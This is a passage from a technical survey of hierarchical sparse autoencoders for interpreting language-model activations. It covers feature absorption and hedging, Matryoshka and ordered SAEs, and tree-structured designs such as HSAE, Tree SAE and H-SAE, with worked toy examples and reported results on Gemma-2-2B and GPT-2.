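The rules differ mainly in the last row. Chipman (1994), in *Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors*, illustrates the effect of this difference in regression, where an interaction AB has the main effects A and B as parents. He simulated 50 observations from a model with A and AB but not B. A hard rule requiring both parents gave this true model zero probability. When Chipman allowed AB with probability 0.01 if only one parent was active, the true model's prior probability was 0.0012 and its posterior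 probability was 0.128. With three times as much noise, the posterior probability was only 0.045.

A probability model can also include a hard rule. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) describes priors that first draw a random tree, then strengths for the atoms in it, leaving all other coefficients at zero. *Bayesian Variable Selection on Model Spaces Constrained by Heredity Conditions* (2013) builds on Chipman's work and compares five priors for such restricted sets of models, including some that treat the switching probability as unknown.

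When atoms are learned, the soft rule protects the parent from absorption less than the table suggests. In the comma example, a merged atom p + c represents each comma with the parent off. This raises the negative log probability by 4.71 − 3.22 = 1.49, but using one fewer slab coefficient also lowers it. If all strengths are fixed at 1, the reduction exceeds 1.49 when the slab's standard deviation is more than about seven times the noise's. Absorption therefore becomes more probable under the model as the noise decreases.

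Learning the transition probabilities removes the protection. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, of which 900 have no punctuation, 40 have other marks and 60 have commas. With separate atoms, the parent is on with probability 0.1, and the child is on with probability 0.6 if the parent is on and 0 otherwise. With the merged atom, the parent is on with probability 0.04, and the child is on with probability 0 if the parent is on and 0.0625 otherwise. Both sets of values give the observed states the same probability, so the saved coefficient alone makes the merged atom preferable. A soft tree therefore needs fixed transition probabilities, or at least an upper limit on how often a child can appear without its parent.

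### The strengths decide the child's direction

A hard rule keeps the parent on but still allows the parent–child exchange. The likelihood and the tree prior do not change with t, so only the prior on strengths can make some values of t more probable than others.

Let f be the slab density for the parent's coefficient, and let z_p and z_c be the true strengths. Assume little noise, no preference among atoms, and a child slab that can adapt to any scale. The posterior for t is then proportional to

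Π f(z_p + t z_c),

multiplied over the inputs where the child is active. If f is a Gaussian with mean zero, this is largest at

t = −Σ z_p z_c / Σ z_c².

Positive strengths always make t negative, which means absorption. If all strengths are 1, t is −1, and the child's atom contains the whole parent. Even if the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, t is −0.75. An exponential slab, the counterpart of an L1 penalty with nonnegative coefficients, lowers t until the parent's coefficient reaches zero on some input.

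The posterior can also concentrate around the wrong value. With 60 commas of strength 1 and a zero-mean slab of standard deviation 1, it is centred on t = −1 with a standard deviation of 0.13, although the true value is 0. More data would narrow the posterior without moving its centre.

A slab with a learned mean works better, provided the parent also occurs alone, because the model can estimate the parent's average strength from the inputs where it does. If the strengths are independent, the estimate of t then approaches 0 as the data grow.

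A prior can also leave t undetermined by the data. A *g-prior* gives the strengths a covariance proportional to the inverse of the atoms' matrix of inner products, so the distribution of reconstructions depends only on the span of the active atoms. When the parent is always active with the child, an exchange doesn't change that span, so the posterior on t is the same as the prior.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian CART*, Castillo and Ročková (2019) show that a common Bayesian method for fitting step functions amounts to a variant of the g-prior on a random tree of wavelets. They prove that the method's largest error at any point shrinks at a nearly optimal rate. But their wavelets are not learned from the data by sparse coding, and even if they were, an accurate estimate of the function would not determine t.

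In Chipman's regressions, a version of the exchange is plainly a matter of convention. Moving A's zero point by one unit turns the interaction AB into (A + 1)B = AB + B, so the child now includes one of its parents, B. Chipman notes that such changes don't affect the hard rule requiring both parents, but they do affect a rule requiring only one.

### A difference of means

An assumption about the strengths can identify the child's atom without a particular slab. Write an activation as x = z_p a_p + z_c a_c + e, where e contains everything else. Compare the average activation when parent and child are both active with the average when only the parent is:

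E[x | both] − E[x | parent only] = E[z_c | both] a_c + (E[z_p | both] − E[z_p | parent only]) a_p + change in the mean of e.

If the parent's strength has the same distribution whether or not the child is active, the middle term is zero. If the other features also have the same average contribution in both groups, the difference is proportional to a_c.

For the commas, this gives (p + c) − p = c, the direction that an L1 penalty loses. The method works even with an absorbed dictionary, because the merged atom marks the commas and the damaged parent atom marks the other punctuation. An exchange would change the parent's average on commas by t times the child's average strength, so the two averages stay equal only if t = 0.

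With 60 commas, 40 other marks and a parent strength that varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, sampling error adds or subtracts about 0.1 units of the parent's direction. Siblings can cause a larger error. If half the other marks were question marks with direction q, the difference would be c − q/2, so the comparison group should exclude inputs with any of the parent's known children.

Wavelet coefficients can be positive or negative and average about zero, so their means tell us nothing. The covariance matrices can help instead. If parent and child strengths are independent and e has the same covariance in both groups and is uncorrelated with the strengths, then

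Cov(x | both) − Cov(x | parent only) = Var(z_c) a_c a_cᵀ,

and a_c is the only direction in which the variance changes.

Both methods need inputs where the parent is active without the child. If there are none, as in Theorem 3 of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, but the parent's direction is known, one can choose t so that the parent's and child's coefficients are uncorrelated on inputs where the child is active. Independence would therefore determine the directions that their theorem does not determine, as long as the child's strength varies.

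### What can be checked

Some value of t always makes the parent's averages equal, so we cannot use the activations to check whether they are. After choosing t, we can test the rest of the independence assumption by checking whether the parent's coefficients have the same spread and shape in both groups, and whether they are uncorrelated with the child's strength.

These tests detect some failures. Suppose an active child always adds 0.5 to the parent's strength, and the child's own strength is uniform between 0 and 1. The difference of means then points along a_c + a_p. But the parent's corrected coefficient falls as the child's strength rises, with a correlation of −0.71 if the two original strengths have equal variance, so the test would reveal a problem.

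If the child instead adds half of its own strength to the parent, the difference of means points along a_c + 0.5a_p, and the corrected coefficients pass every test. We can then describe the same activations by saying either that commas strengthen the punctuation feature or that the comma direction contains some punctuation.

This could easily happen with concepts that have typical and untypical members. If a network represents robins as more birdlike than average and penguins as less so, the estimated robin atom will have a positive component along "bird" and the penguin atom a negative one. Suppose the two refinements have length one and are orthogonal to each other and to "bird". If the components along "bird" are plus and minus 0.5, the estimated atoms have a cosine similarity of −0.2 instead of 0.

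The assumption looks doubtful for wavelets, where the atoms are known. *Compressive Imaging using Approximate Message Passing and a Markov-Tree Prior* (2011) describes the usual pattern in photographs, where a large parent makes it likely that some of its children are large too. Parents are then stronger on average when a child is active. The two-state Markov tree captures this only through the on and off states, and treats the strengths as independent once the states are known.

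A factor that scales the whole activation up or down would also link the strengths. If this factor has the same distribution in both groups, the difference of means is still correct, but the covariance methods are not. A disagreement between the estimates can therefore be a sign of such a factor.

We can still bound t without assuming that the parent's average strength is exactly equal in the two groups. For example, if it differs by at most 0.1 and the child's average strength is 1, the estimated atom contains at most 0.1 units too much or too little of the parent's direction, apart from sampling error and the influence of other features. The 0.1 limit on the difference between groups has to come from information other than the activations.

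## Training nested dictionaries on network activations

Nested training needs only an order for the atoms, not a tree or a distribution for feature strengths. It trains the first few atoms to reconstruct every activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues call the result a *Matryoshka SAE*, after the nested Russian dolls.

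### The loss

One first chooses sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, where mₙ is the size of the whole dictionary. The reconstruction from the first m atoms is

x̂_m = b + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m,

and the loss adds up the errors at all the chosen sizes:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux.

The last term revives atoms that have stopped firing. The encoder computes the code once, so an atom has the same coefficient in every reconstruction that includes it. The first atoms affect all n reconstruction errors, while the last atoms affect only one. Gradient descent sorts concepts into levels without manual assignment.

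For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five fixed nested dictionary sizes: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 atoms. BatchTopK selected the active atoms from the whole dictionary. In smaller experiments, they drew ten sizes at random for each batch, mostly small ones, and always included the full dictionary. Fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma. Using five sizes increased training time by about half.

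The loss term for inactive atoms normally trains them on the error left by the full dictionary, which is much smaller than the error the first level has to reduce. *SynthSAEBench* therefore computes a separate term for each level and reports better results, especially with few active atoms.

### Why a later atom cannot take over

In the comma example, let p be the only atom in the first level and put the comma's atom in the second. The total squared errors over the 100 inputs are:

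| Atoms | First level | Whole dictionary | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 60 | 0 | 160 |
| p and p + c | 120 | 0 | 100 |

With separate atoms, the first level reconstructs p on every comma and misses only c. With the merged atom, the parent is off on commas, so the first level reconstructs nothing there. The parent cannot switch on for the first level alone because both levels share its coefficient.

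If the loss includes a penalty of λ per coefficient at each level, absorption (switching the parent off on a comma) reduces the penalty by 2λ but adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the loss only if λ exceeds ½. In a flat dictionary, absorption lowers the loss for any positive λ. With BatchTopK, the protection against absorption depends on how many coefficients are allowed. If the 100 inputs may use only 100 coefficients in total, the two dictionaries have the same error, 120.

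The first level also determines the parent–child exchange. Suppose the parent's atom is correct and is the only first-level atom active on an input. The first-level error is then smallest when the parent's coefficient equals the projection of the input onto that atom, and the remainder, which the child must fit, is perpendicular to the parent's atom. Nesting therefore sets t to the value that makes the two atoms perpendicular. Like the correction after tree-norm training, this choice hides any real overlap between the network's directions.

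### From toy trees to Gemma

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the proof of absorption under L1 compares dictionaries only within a one-parameter family, with perpendicular features of equal strength and no offsets, so it does not establish that the best dictionary overall absorbs. Trained toy models do absorb, so Bussmann and colleagues began with one. They generated data from a tree of 20 binary features in 20 dimensions, with about 1.2 active per input, and trained a flat and a nested SAE with 20 atoms each. Parents stopped firing when their children fired in the flat SAE but kept firing in the nested one, whose atoms matched the true directions apart from small overlaps.

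The next experiment used a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A flat SAE with 300 atoms had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 atoms, the corresponding atom skipped "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own atoms. A nested SAE with 25,000 atoms and the same sparsity had atoms for Lily, for Sue and for female names, and an atom for female words that didn't skip those two names. This is the pattern one would hope for, though it is only one example, chosen by hand.

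On Gemma-2-2B they compared SAEs with 65,536 atoms, all trained on 500 million tokens. With 40 active atoms per input, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Atoms needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The loss of two percentage points is expected, since absorption uses a limited number of atoms efficiently. The loss seems to have little effect on the language model's predictions. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from either SAE harmed its predictions about equally, at least with many active atoms. The nested SAE was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. Its atoms shared less information. A small second SAE trained on the atoms explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. Nesting brought no clear benefit on models trained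 to play chess and Othello, where the true board features are known.

An earlier write-up, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), reports that about 22 of the 32 active atoms per input came from the first level, which consists of the first 2,304 atoms in a dictionary of 36,864. Automatic interpretability scores were slightly higher than BatchTopK's for early atoms and slightly lower for late ones, though the differences may be noise.

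These results depend on the chosen sizes. Bussmann and colleagues found that using three levels instead of five improved reconstruction but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but made reconstruction and interpretability significantly worse, so they chose five as a compromise.

Nesting does not prevent a child from absorbing a parent in the same level, because every loss term includes either both atoms or neither. In the Gemma dictionary, the last level adds 34,816 atoms, more than half the total. Choosing level sizes at random helps, since a boundary sometimes falls between the two atoms, but it rarely separates neighbouring atoms. The absorption test uses first-letter features, which are common and probably sit in the early levels, so the absorption rate of 0.05 may not hold for rare parents. The test also misses soft absorption, which occurs in Matryoshka SAEs.

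### A parent that depends on its children's frequencies

The first level learns whatever reduces the squared error most. This is the parent only in special cases, although the toy results suggest otherwise.

The H-SAE also trains its parents to reconstruct inputs on their own, and it has the same problem when every parent comes with exactly one child. For example, suppose a parent a has two equally likely children, b₁ and b₂, and all three are mutually perpendicular with length and strength one, so that the inputs are a + b₁ and a + b₂. The best single first-level atom is again the family mean, which has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to a. It leaves a squared error of ½ on each input, while a itself would leave 1.

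The second level does not correct this because it still reconstructs both inputs exactly, using only child atoms along b₁ − b₂ and b₂ − b₁. These atoms point in opposite directions, although the true children are perpendicular.

If each child occurs on only 10% of the parent's inputs and the parent is alone on the other 80%, the first-level loss gives an atom with a cosine of 0.99 to a. Adding the second level improves this further, because a tilted atom cannot reconstruct the inputs that contain the parent alone. The table gives the cosine between the learned parent and a for several frequencies, assuming that child atoms stay off when only the parent is present:

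| Inputs with b₁, with b₂, with neither | First-level loss only | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The "parent" thus depends on how often its children occur in the training text, even if the network stays the same.

In the last two rows, the data do not determine the parent's direction, so the learned atom is as legitimate a choice as any other. In the first two rows it is not, because the inputs with the parent alone determine a exactly. The nested SAE's parent atom has the right firing set there but a tilted direction, while a flat SAE that absorbs the children would have the right direction but the wrong firing set.

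What the first level learns depends on the strength of features as well as their frequency. Suppose a parent feature has strength 1, and its only child has strength 3 and occurs on half of the parent's inputs. The best first-level atom then has a cosine of 0.94 with the child's direction and only 0.35 with the parent's. Nesting sorts atoms by how much error they remove, and this order often, but not always, matches how general they are.

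*HiPACE* has the same difficulty in its analysis of nested training. In its data model, the average input contains the family's shared direction plus a part of every child, so its argument that the smallest level recovers the shared direction needs an additional assumption about centring, symmetry or the optimisation.

### Feature hedging and the attempt to balance it

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this tilt as a general problem of narrow SAEs. When there are fewer atoms than features, an atom can reduce the reconstruction error by including parts of other features that are correlated with its own, which the paper calls *hedging*. Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows, while hedging gets worse as it shrinks. The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are small dictionaries, so nesting reduces absorption but makes hedging worse.

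They trained an SAE with a single atom on two perpendicular features, where the child occurred on a fifth of the parent's inputs. The atom's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent, which agrees well with the ratio of 0.24 given by the calculation behind the table above. A stronger L1 penalty did not correct this tilt, because the tilted atom fires on the same inputs as the correct one. When the second feature was less common in the presence of the first, the atom's component along the second feature was negative. When the two were independent, the atom had no component along the second feature, but the fixed offset contained 0.2 units of it, matching its frequency of 20%.

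To measure hedging in language models, where the true features are unknown, the researchers added 64 atoms to a trained SAE and trained it further. If the old atoms had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new atoms now represent. The researchers measured how far the old atoms moved within the span of the new ones, and subtracted their movement within the span of 64 random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of up to about 4,000 atoms than in larger ones, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case, a new atom responded to style sheets linked from web pages, and the old atom that changed most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used for such links. Plausibly, the old atom represented a parent feature and lost part of the child feature that had been mixed into it.

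Their remedy is to weight the levels:

Σ_m β_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux.

With an L1 penalty, the weight also applies to each level's penalty. Equal weights give an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting all weights except the last to zero gives a flat one. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so an intermediate weight can make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with a parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced a nearly perfect SAE.

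On Gemma-2-2B, they used five levels and reduced the weight at each smaller level by multiplying it by a constant factor. With a factor of about 0.75, absorption stayed low and the SAE did better than either a flat or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE at isolating concepts and in sparse probing, where a classifier may use only a few atoms. They could not explain why larger factors worked better for removing spurious correlations.

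Bussmann and colleagues had instead recommended equal weights after a similar experiment. When they gave smaller levels less weight, in proportion to the number of atoms each level adds, reconstruction improved, but absorption increased and spurious correlations were removed less effectively. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since the weights and the tests differed, but they show that no weighting is best for every purpose.

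Chanin and colleagues show that a single balancing weight cannot always suit all features, because the right weight depends on how often and how strongly the children fire. They suggest learning a separate weight for each atom, but without the true features it is hard to see what target to train those weights toward.

### Giving every atom its own level

An earlier form of nesting did not use sparsity. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) studied autoencoders whose hidden units have a fixed order. For each training example, they drew a random number b and dropped every unit after the first b. *σ-PCA* (2023) also describes a deterministic version that sums the reconstruction errors for all values of b, which amounts to a linear Matryoshka SAE with a new level for every unit.

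An ordinary linear autoencoder with K units finds only the subspace spanned by the first K principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Every basis of this subspace gives the same error. Rippel and colleagues prove that nested dropout rules out most of these bases without increasing the reconstruction error. Nested dropout alone does not make the solution unique, but if the decoder's columns must also be perpendicular and have length one, the only solution is the principal components in order.

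If nested dropout were applied without an offset to equal numbers of the inputs a + b₁ and a + b₂, it would return the directions 2a + b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂. The first is the parent listed in the table with a cosine of 0.82. The data determine the plane that the two directions span, and the ordering and perpendicularity select a basis for it. This basis is reproducible, but it need not be the one used to generate the data.

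In principal component analysis, the best subspace of k dimensions always lies inside the best subspace of k + 1, so all the levels can be optimal at once. Sparse dictionaries lack this property. The best single atom for a parent and its children usually does not belong to the best dictionary of three atoms, so training has to trade off performance at one level against performance at another.

The ordered SAE that Wang and colleagues proposed in December 2025 treats every atom as a level. Besides the spark condition, its recovery theorem relies on a lemma that any dictionary minimising the nested loss also minimises the full reconstruction error. Hedging contradicts this lemma. When the true atoms are perpendicular and their coefficients are nonnegative, tilting the first atom slightly towards the later atoms that fire with it reduces the errors of the short prefixes in proportion to the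 tilt, but raises the full error only in proportion to the tilt's square. A small tilt therefore lowers the nested loss, so the true dictionary does not minimise it.

It is also doubtful that the nested loss puts more frequent atoms first. An atom that fires on 10% of inputs with strength 3 can reduce squared error by up to 0.9 units per input on average, while one that fires on 30% of inputs with strength 1 can reduce it by at most 0.3. The loss would tend to put the rarer atom first.

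The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time and some atoms much more common than others. They compared each trained dictionary with the true one and with dictionaries from other random seeds:

| | Mean cosine with true atoms | Mean cosine between seeds | Correlation with true order |
|---|---|---|---|
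| Flat TopK | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, five fixed levels | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka, random levels | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Ordered SAE | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The ordered SAE also had the lowest reconstruction error. This was unexpected, because adding a constraint cannot lower the best achievable error. The flat SAE had presumably stopped at a poor solution. In a second toy experiment, with 32 atoms in 16 dimensions, the ordered SAE had a higher error than the others and similar consistency between seeds, but its atoms were still better ordered. The large gain in the table may therefore be partly due to easier optimisation.

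In dictionaries of 4,096 atoms trained on Gemma-2-2B, the order of the atoms correlated between seeds at almost 0.8. The atoms themselves were more consistent between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs only in the early part of the dictionary, and were less consistent overall. Late atoms receive little training when short prefixes dominate the loss. Rippel and colleagues had the same problem. With a typical setting, the chance of drawing the last of 100 units was about 0.00003, so they froze each unit once it had converged and moved on to the next. Wang and colleagues froze atoms this way in their first toy experiment but not on Gemma.

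They also trained on two different text collections for Pythia-70M, another small language model. When both runs started from the same random weights, the order agreed almost perfectly. But the late atoms had hardly moved from their starting points, so much of that agreement comes from the shared initialisation. With different starting weights, agreement across the two collections was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower than within one collection. Some drop would be expected if the atoms depend on the frequencies in the text.

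### Nesting the sparsity instead of the dictionary

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, also call their method a Matryoshka SAE, but it nests something else. Every level may use the whole dictionary, and the levels differ in how many atoms they may activate. The loss is

Σᵢ αᵢ ‖x − x̂⁽ᵏⁱ⁾‖²,

where x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the reconstruction from the k largest coefficients, and k doubles from one level to the next. The weights αᵢ are either equal or larger for small k.

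The method works well as a flexible alternative to a fixed k. On embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, the version that gives more weight to small k left 0.7% of the variance unexplained with 83% of the coefficients at zero. The version with equal weights left 0.2% unexplained with 75% at zero. TopK SAEs had more zeros but larger errors.

But this method probably does not protect parent features. In the comma example with k = 1 and k = 2, the merged atom p + c reconstructs a comma perfectly at both levels, whereas separate atoms leave an error of 1 at k = 1. The small-k levels therefore reward absorption. The method's hierarchy is based on the size of the coefficients on each input, and a broad feature may have a small coefficient.

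The codes are also less sparse than they look from the percentages. The dictionary has eight atoms per embedding dimension and 17% of them are active, so an input uses about 1.4 atoms per dimension, which is too many for the classical uniqueness theorems for sparse codes to apply.

### A reusable core and a public release

Separate training runs produce different and partly redundant atoms, even with nested dictionary sizes. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) try to extract the atoms that persist across runs. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they score each atom in the smallest level by multiplying its activation by the effect of a small change along its direction on the model's prediction loss. They keep the fewest atoms that account for 90% of the total score and include this core in every level of the next SAE. They copy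 and freeze only the core's encoder weights, and reinitialize everything else.

After seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B, 197 atoms had been in both of the last two cores. SAEs trained with this core did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark scores. The survival of the 197 atoms is limited evidence of stability, because each cycle copies the encoder directions from the previous one instead of finding them again. The selection uses information that the activations lack, namely which directions affect the model's output, but it does not distinguish a parent from a mixture of the parent with its children, since both could score highly.

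Researchers no longer need to train nested dictionaries themselves. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) presents SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release uses Matryoshka training, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. The team behind it has given basic research on SAEs a lower priority, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

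In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used these SAEs to test whether the atoms for a noun stay active when adjectives are added before it. In a clean hierarchy they should, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add active atoms without switching off those for "shovel". They built 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives before a noun and recorded which atoms fired on the noun. Some atoms that were active for the bare noun stopped firing as the description became more specific.

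This could be absorption that nesting failed to prevent. But the network may also represent a noun differently after an adjective, and the lost atoms need not be parents of anything. A Matryoshka SAE cannot help distinguish these explanations, because its levels show which atoms come earlier but not which early atom is the parent of which later one.

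## Training a dictionary with explicit parent–child links

Three recent designs store the parent–child links that a Matryoshka SAE lacks. A fourth has no links, but its encoder favours perpendicular atoms on different levels of a hierarchy. The designs define a parent differently, and these definitions affect the learned atoms at least as much as the training methods do.

### Two meanings of "parent"

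Suppose the data represent commas as p + c, question marks as p + q and other punctuation marks as p, where p, c and q are orthogonal unit vectors. If we define a child as a refinement of its parent, the code for a comma contains both the punctuation atom p and the comma atom c, which adds whatever is special to commas. Tree norms and hard tree constraints assume this definition.

Another option is to define a parent as the sum of its children. A coarse dictionary and a fine one then each describe the whole input, and a link means that the coarse atom's output should match the combined output of the fine atoms below it. The fine dictionary has to describe the input without the coarse one, so its comma atom must be p + c.

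| | Child refines parent | Parent equals sum of children |
|---|---|---|
| Child atoms | c, q | p + c, p + q, p |
| Atoms that rebuild a comma | parent and child | child alone |
| Cosine between comma and question-mark atoms | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cosine between comma atom and p | 0 | 0.71 |
| Parent active without a child | allowed | an error |

The atom p + c counts as absorbed under the first definition but is correct under the second. If p is known, subtracting it turns one set of atoms into the other, so both definitions fit the data equally well. The choice still matters when someone adds a comma atom to an activation, because the first kind adds only what distinguishes commas, while the second also adds the punctuation feature.

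### HSAE: a parent as the sum of its children

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, use the second definition in their HSAE, which is a different design from the similarly named H-SAE. They train four JumpReLU SAEs side by side, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 atoms. Let f_ℓ,i(x) be the output of atom i at level ℓ, meaning its coefficient times its direction, and let C(ℓ, i) be its children at level ℓ + 1. Each atom has at most one parent. The loss for an input x is

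Σ_ℓ (‖x − x̂_ℓ‖² + λ_ℓ‖z_ℓ‖₀) + ρ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ ‖f_ℓ,i(x) − Σ_j∈C(ℓ,i) f_ℓ+1,j(x)‖²,

where x̂_ℓ is the reconstruction from level ℓ alone, ‖z_ℓ‖₀ is the number of active atoms there, and ρ is 0.01. The last term covers only atoms that have children.

Training also swaps a random 5% of the parents for the sum of their children when it computes a level's reconstruction. (The paper's formula has the two cases the wrong way round and would swap 95%, but the text makes the intention clear.)

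The last term of the loss cannot reach zero in a useful hierarchy. A parent's output always lies along one line, so when the comma atom is the only active child, it would have to point along that line to match the parent exactly. So would the question-mark atom, and all siblings would end up parallel. ρ therefore has to be small. Luo and colleagues found that raising ρ brings the levels into closer agreement but eventually lowers the variance explained. A ρ of 0.01 shrinks the c in p + c by only about 1%.

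The fine atoms therefore get their directions almost entirely from reconstruction and sparsity at their own level. The parent–child exchange does not arise between levels, because the model never adds a parent's output to its child's. The coarse atom is a kind of average. For example, if the data contain only commas and question marks in equal numbers, it points along the family mean, like the first-level atom of a Matryoshka SAE.

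Every 5,000 steps, each fine atom is matched to the atom one level up whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. That atom becomes its parent, except for the 20% of fine atoms whose closest matches are least similar, which get no parent. Choosing parents by decoder direction or by co-activation instead gave nearly the same results.

For the main experiment, Luo and colleagues used 100 million activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 50 active atoms per level. As a baseline, they trained four separate SAEs and linked them afterwards by the same similarity rule.

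| | HSAE | Separate SAEs, linked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parent active when child is | 77% | 66% |
| Child active when parent is | 43% | 34% |
| Parent–child mismatch | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Variance explained, 16,384 atoms | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Absorption, 16,384 atoms | 0.078 | 0.156 |

The mismatch score counts, apparently per input, the errors made by predicting that a parent is active whenever any of its children is. Reconstruction is practically the same in both columns, and other benchmarks gave mixed results.

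HSAE was not designed to halve absorption, and the benefit appears mainly in the two larger dictionaries. With 2,048 atoms, it had slightly more absorption than the baseline (0.017 against 0.012). The reduction in the larger dictionaries may occur because a coarse "starts with S" atom that fires on "short" pushes its children to produce the same output on that word. A fine "starts with S" atom that skips "short" would then raise the loss, unless the atom for "short" has the same parent.

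The loss directly penalises disagreement between parents and children, so their better agreement is less impressive than it looks. When Luo and colleagues fixed the links early in training and never revised them, the mismatch was 24.2, and about 80% of the improvement over the baseline remained. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from atoms adapting to the links they have rather than from finding better links.

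Some links may also join two copies of one feature. If 80% of the 4,096 atoms on the second level have parents among the 2,048 on the first, first-level atoms have only 1.6 children on average. An only child could be the same feature as its parent, learned again in a larger dictionary. First-level atoms with several children were slightly more interpretable than those with one.

Luo and colleagues also showed 5,000 linked pairs to a language model, Qwen3-Max, which accepted HSAE's pairs more often than the baseline's. This is better evidence that the links are meaningful, but the model had to judge only whether either atom was a narrower version of the other, so a "yes" does not confirm which one is the parent.

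The results also depend on the language model. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the parent was active only 35% of the time that its child was, compared with 31% for the baseline. Since the child usually fired without its parent, these are hardly parent–child links in the usual sense.

### Tree SAE: a gate on every child

*Tree SAE* adopts the first definition and builds the tree constraint into the encoder. If oᵢ is the ordinary coefficient of atom i, its final coefficient is

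zᵢ = oᵢ if the atom hangs from the root, and zᵢ = oᵢ · 1[z_parent > 0] otherwise.

The root is imaginary and always on. The atoms form L layers, and an atom's parent can be in any earlier layer. Each layer keeps a fixed number of its largest coefficients. The loss is

Σ_l ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂_l)‖² + Σ_l α_l ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂_l) − ê_l‖²,

where x̂_l is layer l's contribution to the reconstruction, and ê_l is an attempt by dead atoms in that layer to reconstruct the remaining error. The first sum is the Matryoshka loss. In the main experiments, α was 1/32 for the first layer and zero for the others.

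The gate prevents full absorption, because a merged comma atom could not fire with its parent off, but it would still allow the parent to fire only faintly on commas. The error at the first layer penalizes such faint activation and, as in nested training, pushes the child's atom towards a right angle with the parent's.

The paper offers a proof that this loss keeps a parent relevant to its child. The proof covers only a single concept, for which the loss reaches zero only if the parent's atom is the concept itself and the child contributes nothing. This rules out an irrelevant parent, but for the child to be a refinement, the parent must also represent other inputs, which the proof leaves out.

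In a trained Tree SAE, the absolute cosine similarity between parent and child atoms averaged 0.044. It averaged 0.060 for pairs from a flat TopK SAE in which one atom was always active when the other was, and would average about 0.03 for two random directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Near-perpendicular pairs are therefore not evidence that an SAE was trained with a tree structure.

Training assigns children to parents by workload rather than similarity. A parent's workload is its total loss over all inputs where it fires. Training divides this total by the parent's number of children and chooses the allocation that makes the smallest loss per child as large as possible. A greedy method finds this allocation by giving each child in turn to the parent that would have the highest loss per child after receiving it. For example, if three parents have total losses of 60, 30 and 10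 and there are five children to place, the parents can get three, two and none.

Only dead children, which have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens, move. At first, therefore, a link does not reflect a relationship in meaning between parent and child. That relationship develops as the child learns whatever its parent leaves unexplained.

The main experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, 500 million tokens, and a dictionary of 24,576 atoms arranged in two or four layers, with 32 to 80 atoms active per input. Much of the code remains flat, since in the four-layer model with about 32 active atoms, 21 of them belong to the first layer and have no parent except the root.

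On the first-letter tests, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and less than TopK SAEs. They reconstructed the activations clearly better than either. This may be because a gated child's encoder has fewer tokens to distinguish between. For example, the encoder for a comma feature with a punctuation parent only has to distinguish commas from other punctuation marks, not from every other token.

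To judge the links, the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise the inputs on which a child fires. A pair passed if the parent's and the child's atoms were both among the five that aligned best with the probe. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in the other designs, including when the researchers ignored the tree and searched for pairs by co-activation. The loss favours parents that help reconstruct their children's inputs, so Tree SAEs had an advantage on this test, but some of their links still failed. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, so they at least cover different cases.

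### H-SAE: children with a permanent place

The H-SAE from *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* also treats a child as a refinement, so that "corgi" is "dog" plus "corgi, given dog". Its reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ_j∈K (z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j x)),

where K contains the 32 top-level atoms with the largest coefficients. For each of them, the matrix V_j compresses the input to 4 numbers if the parent has 16 children and to 8 if it has 64. The parent's small SAE then picks one child, and U_j maps the result back to the full space. The links are part of the wiring and never change.

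Besides the error of the full reconstruction and that of the top level alone, the loss includes a small L1 penalty and the term

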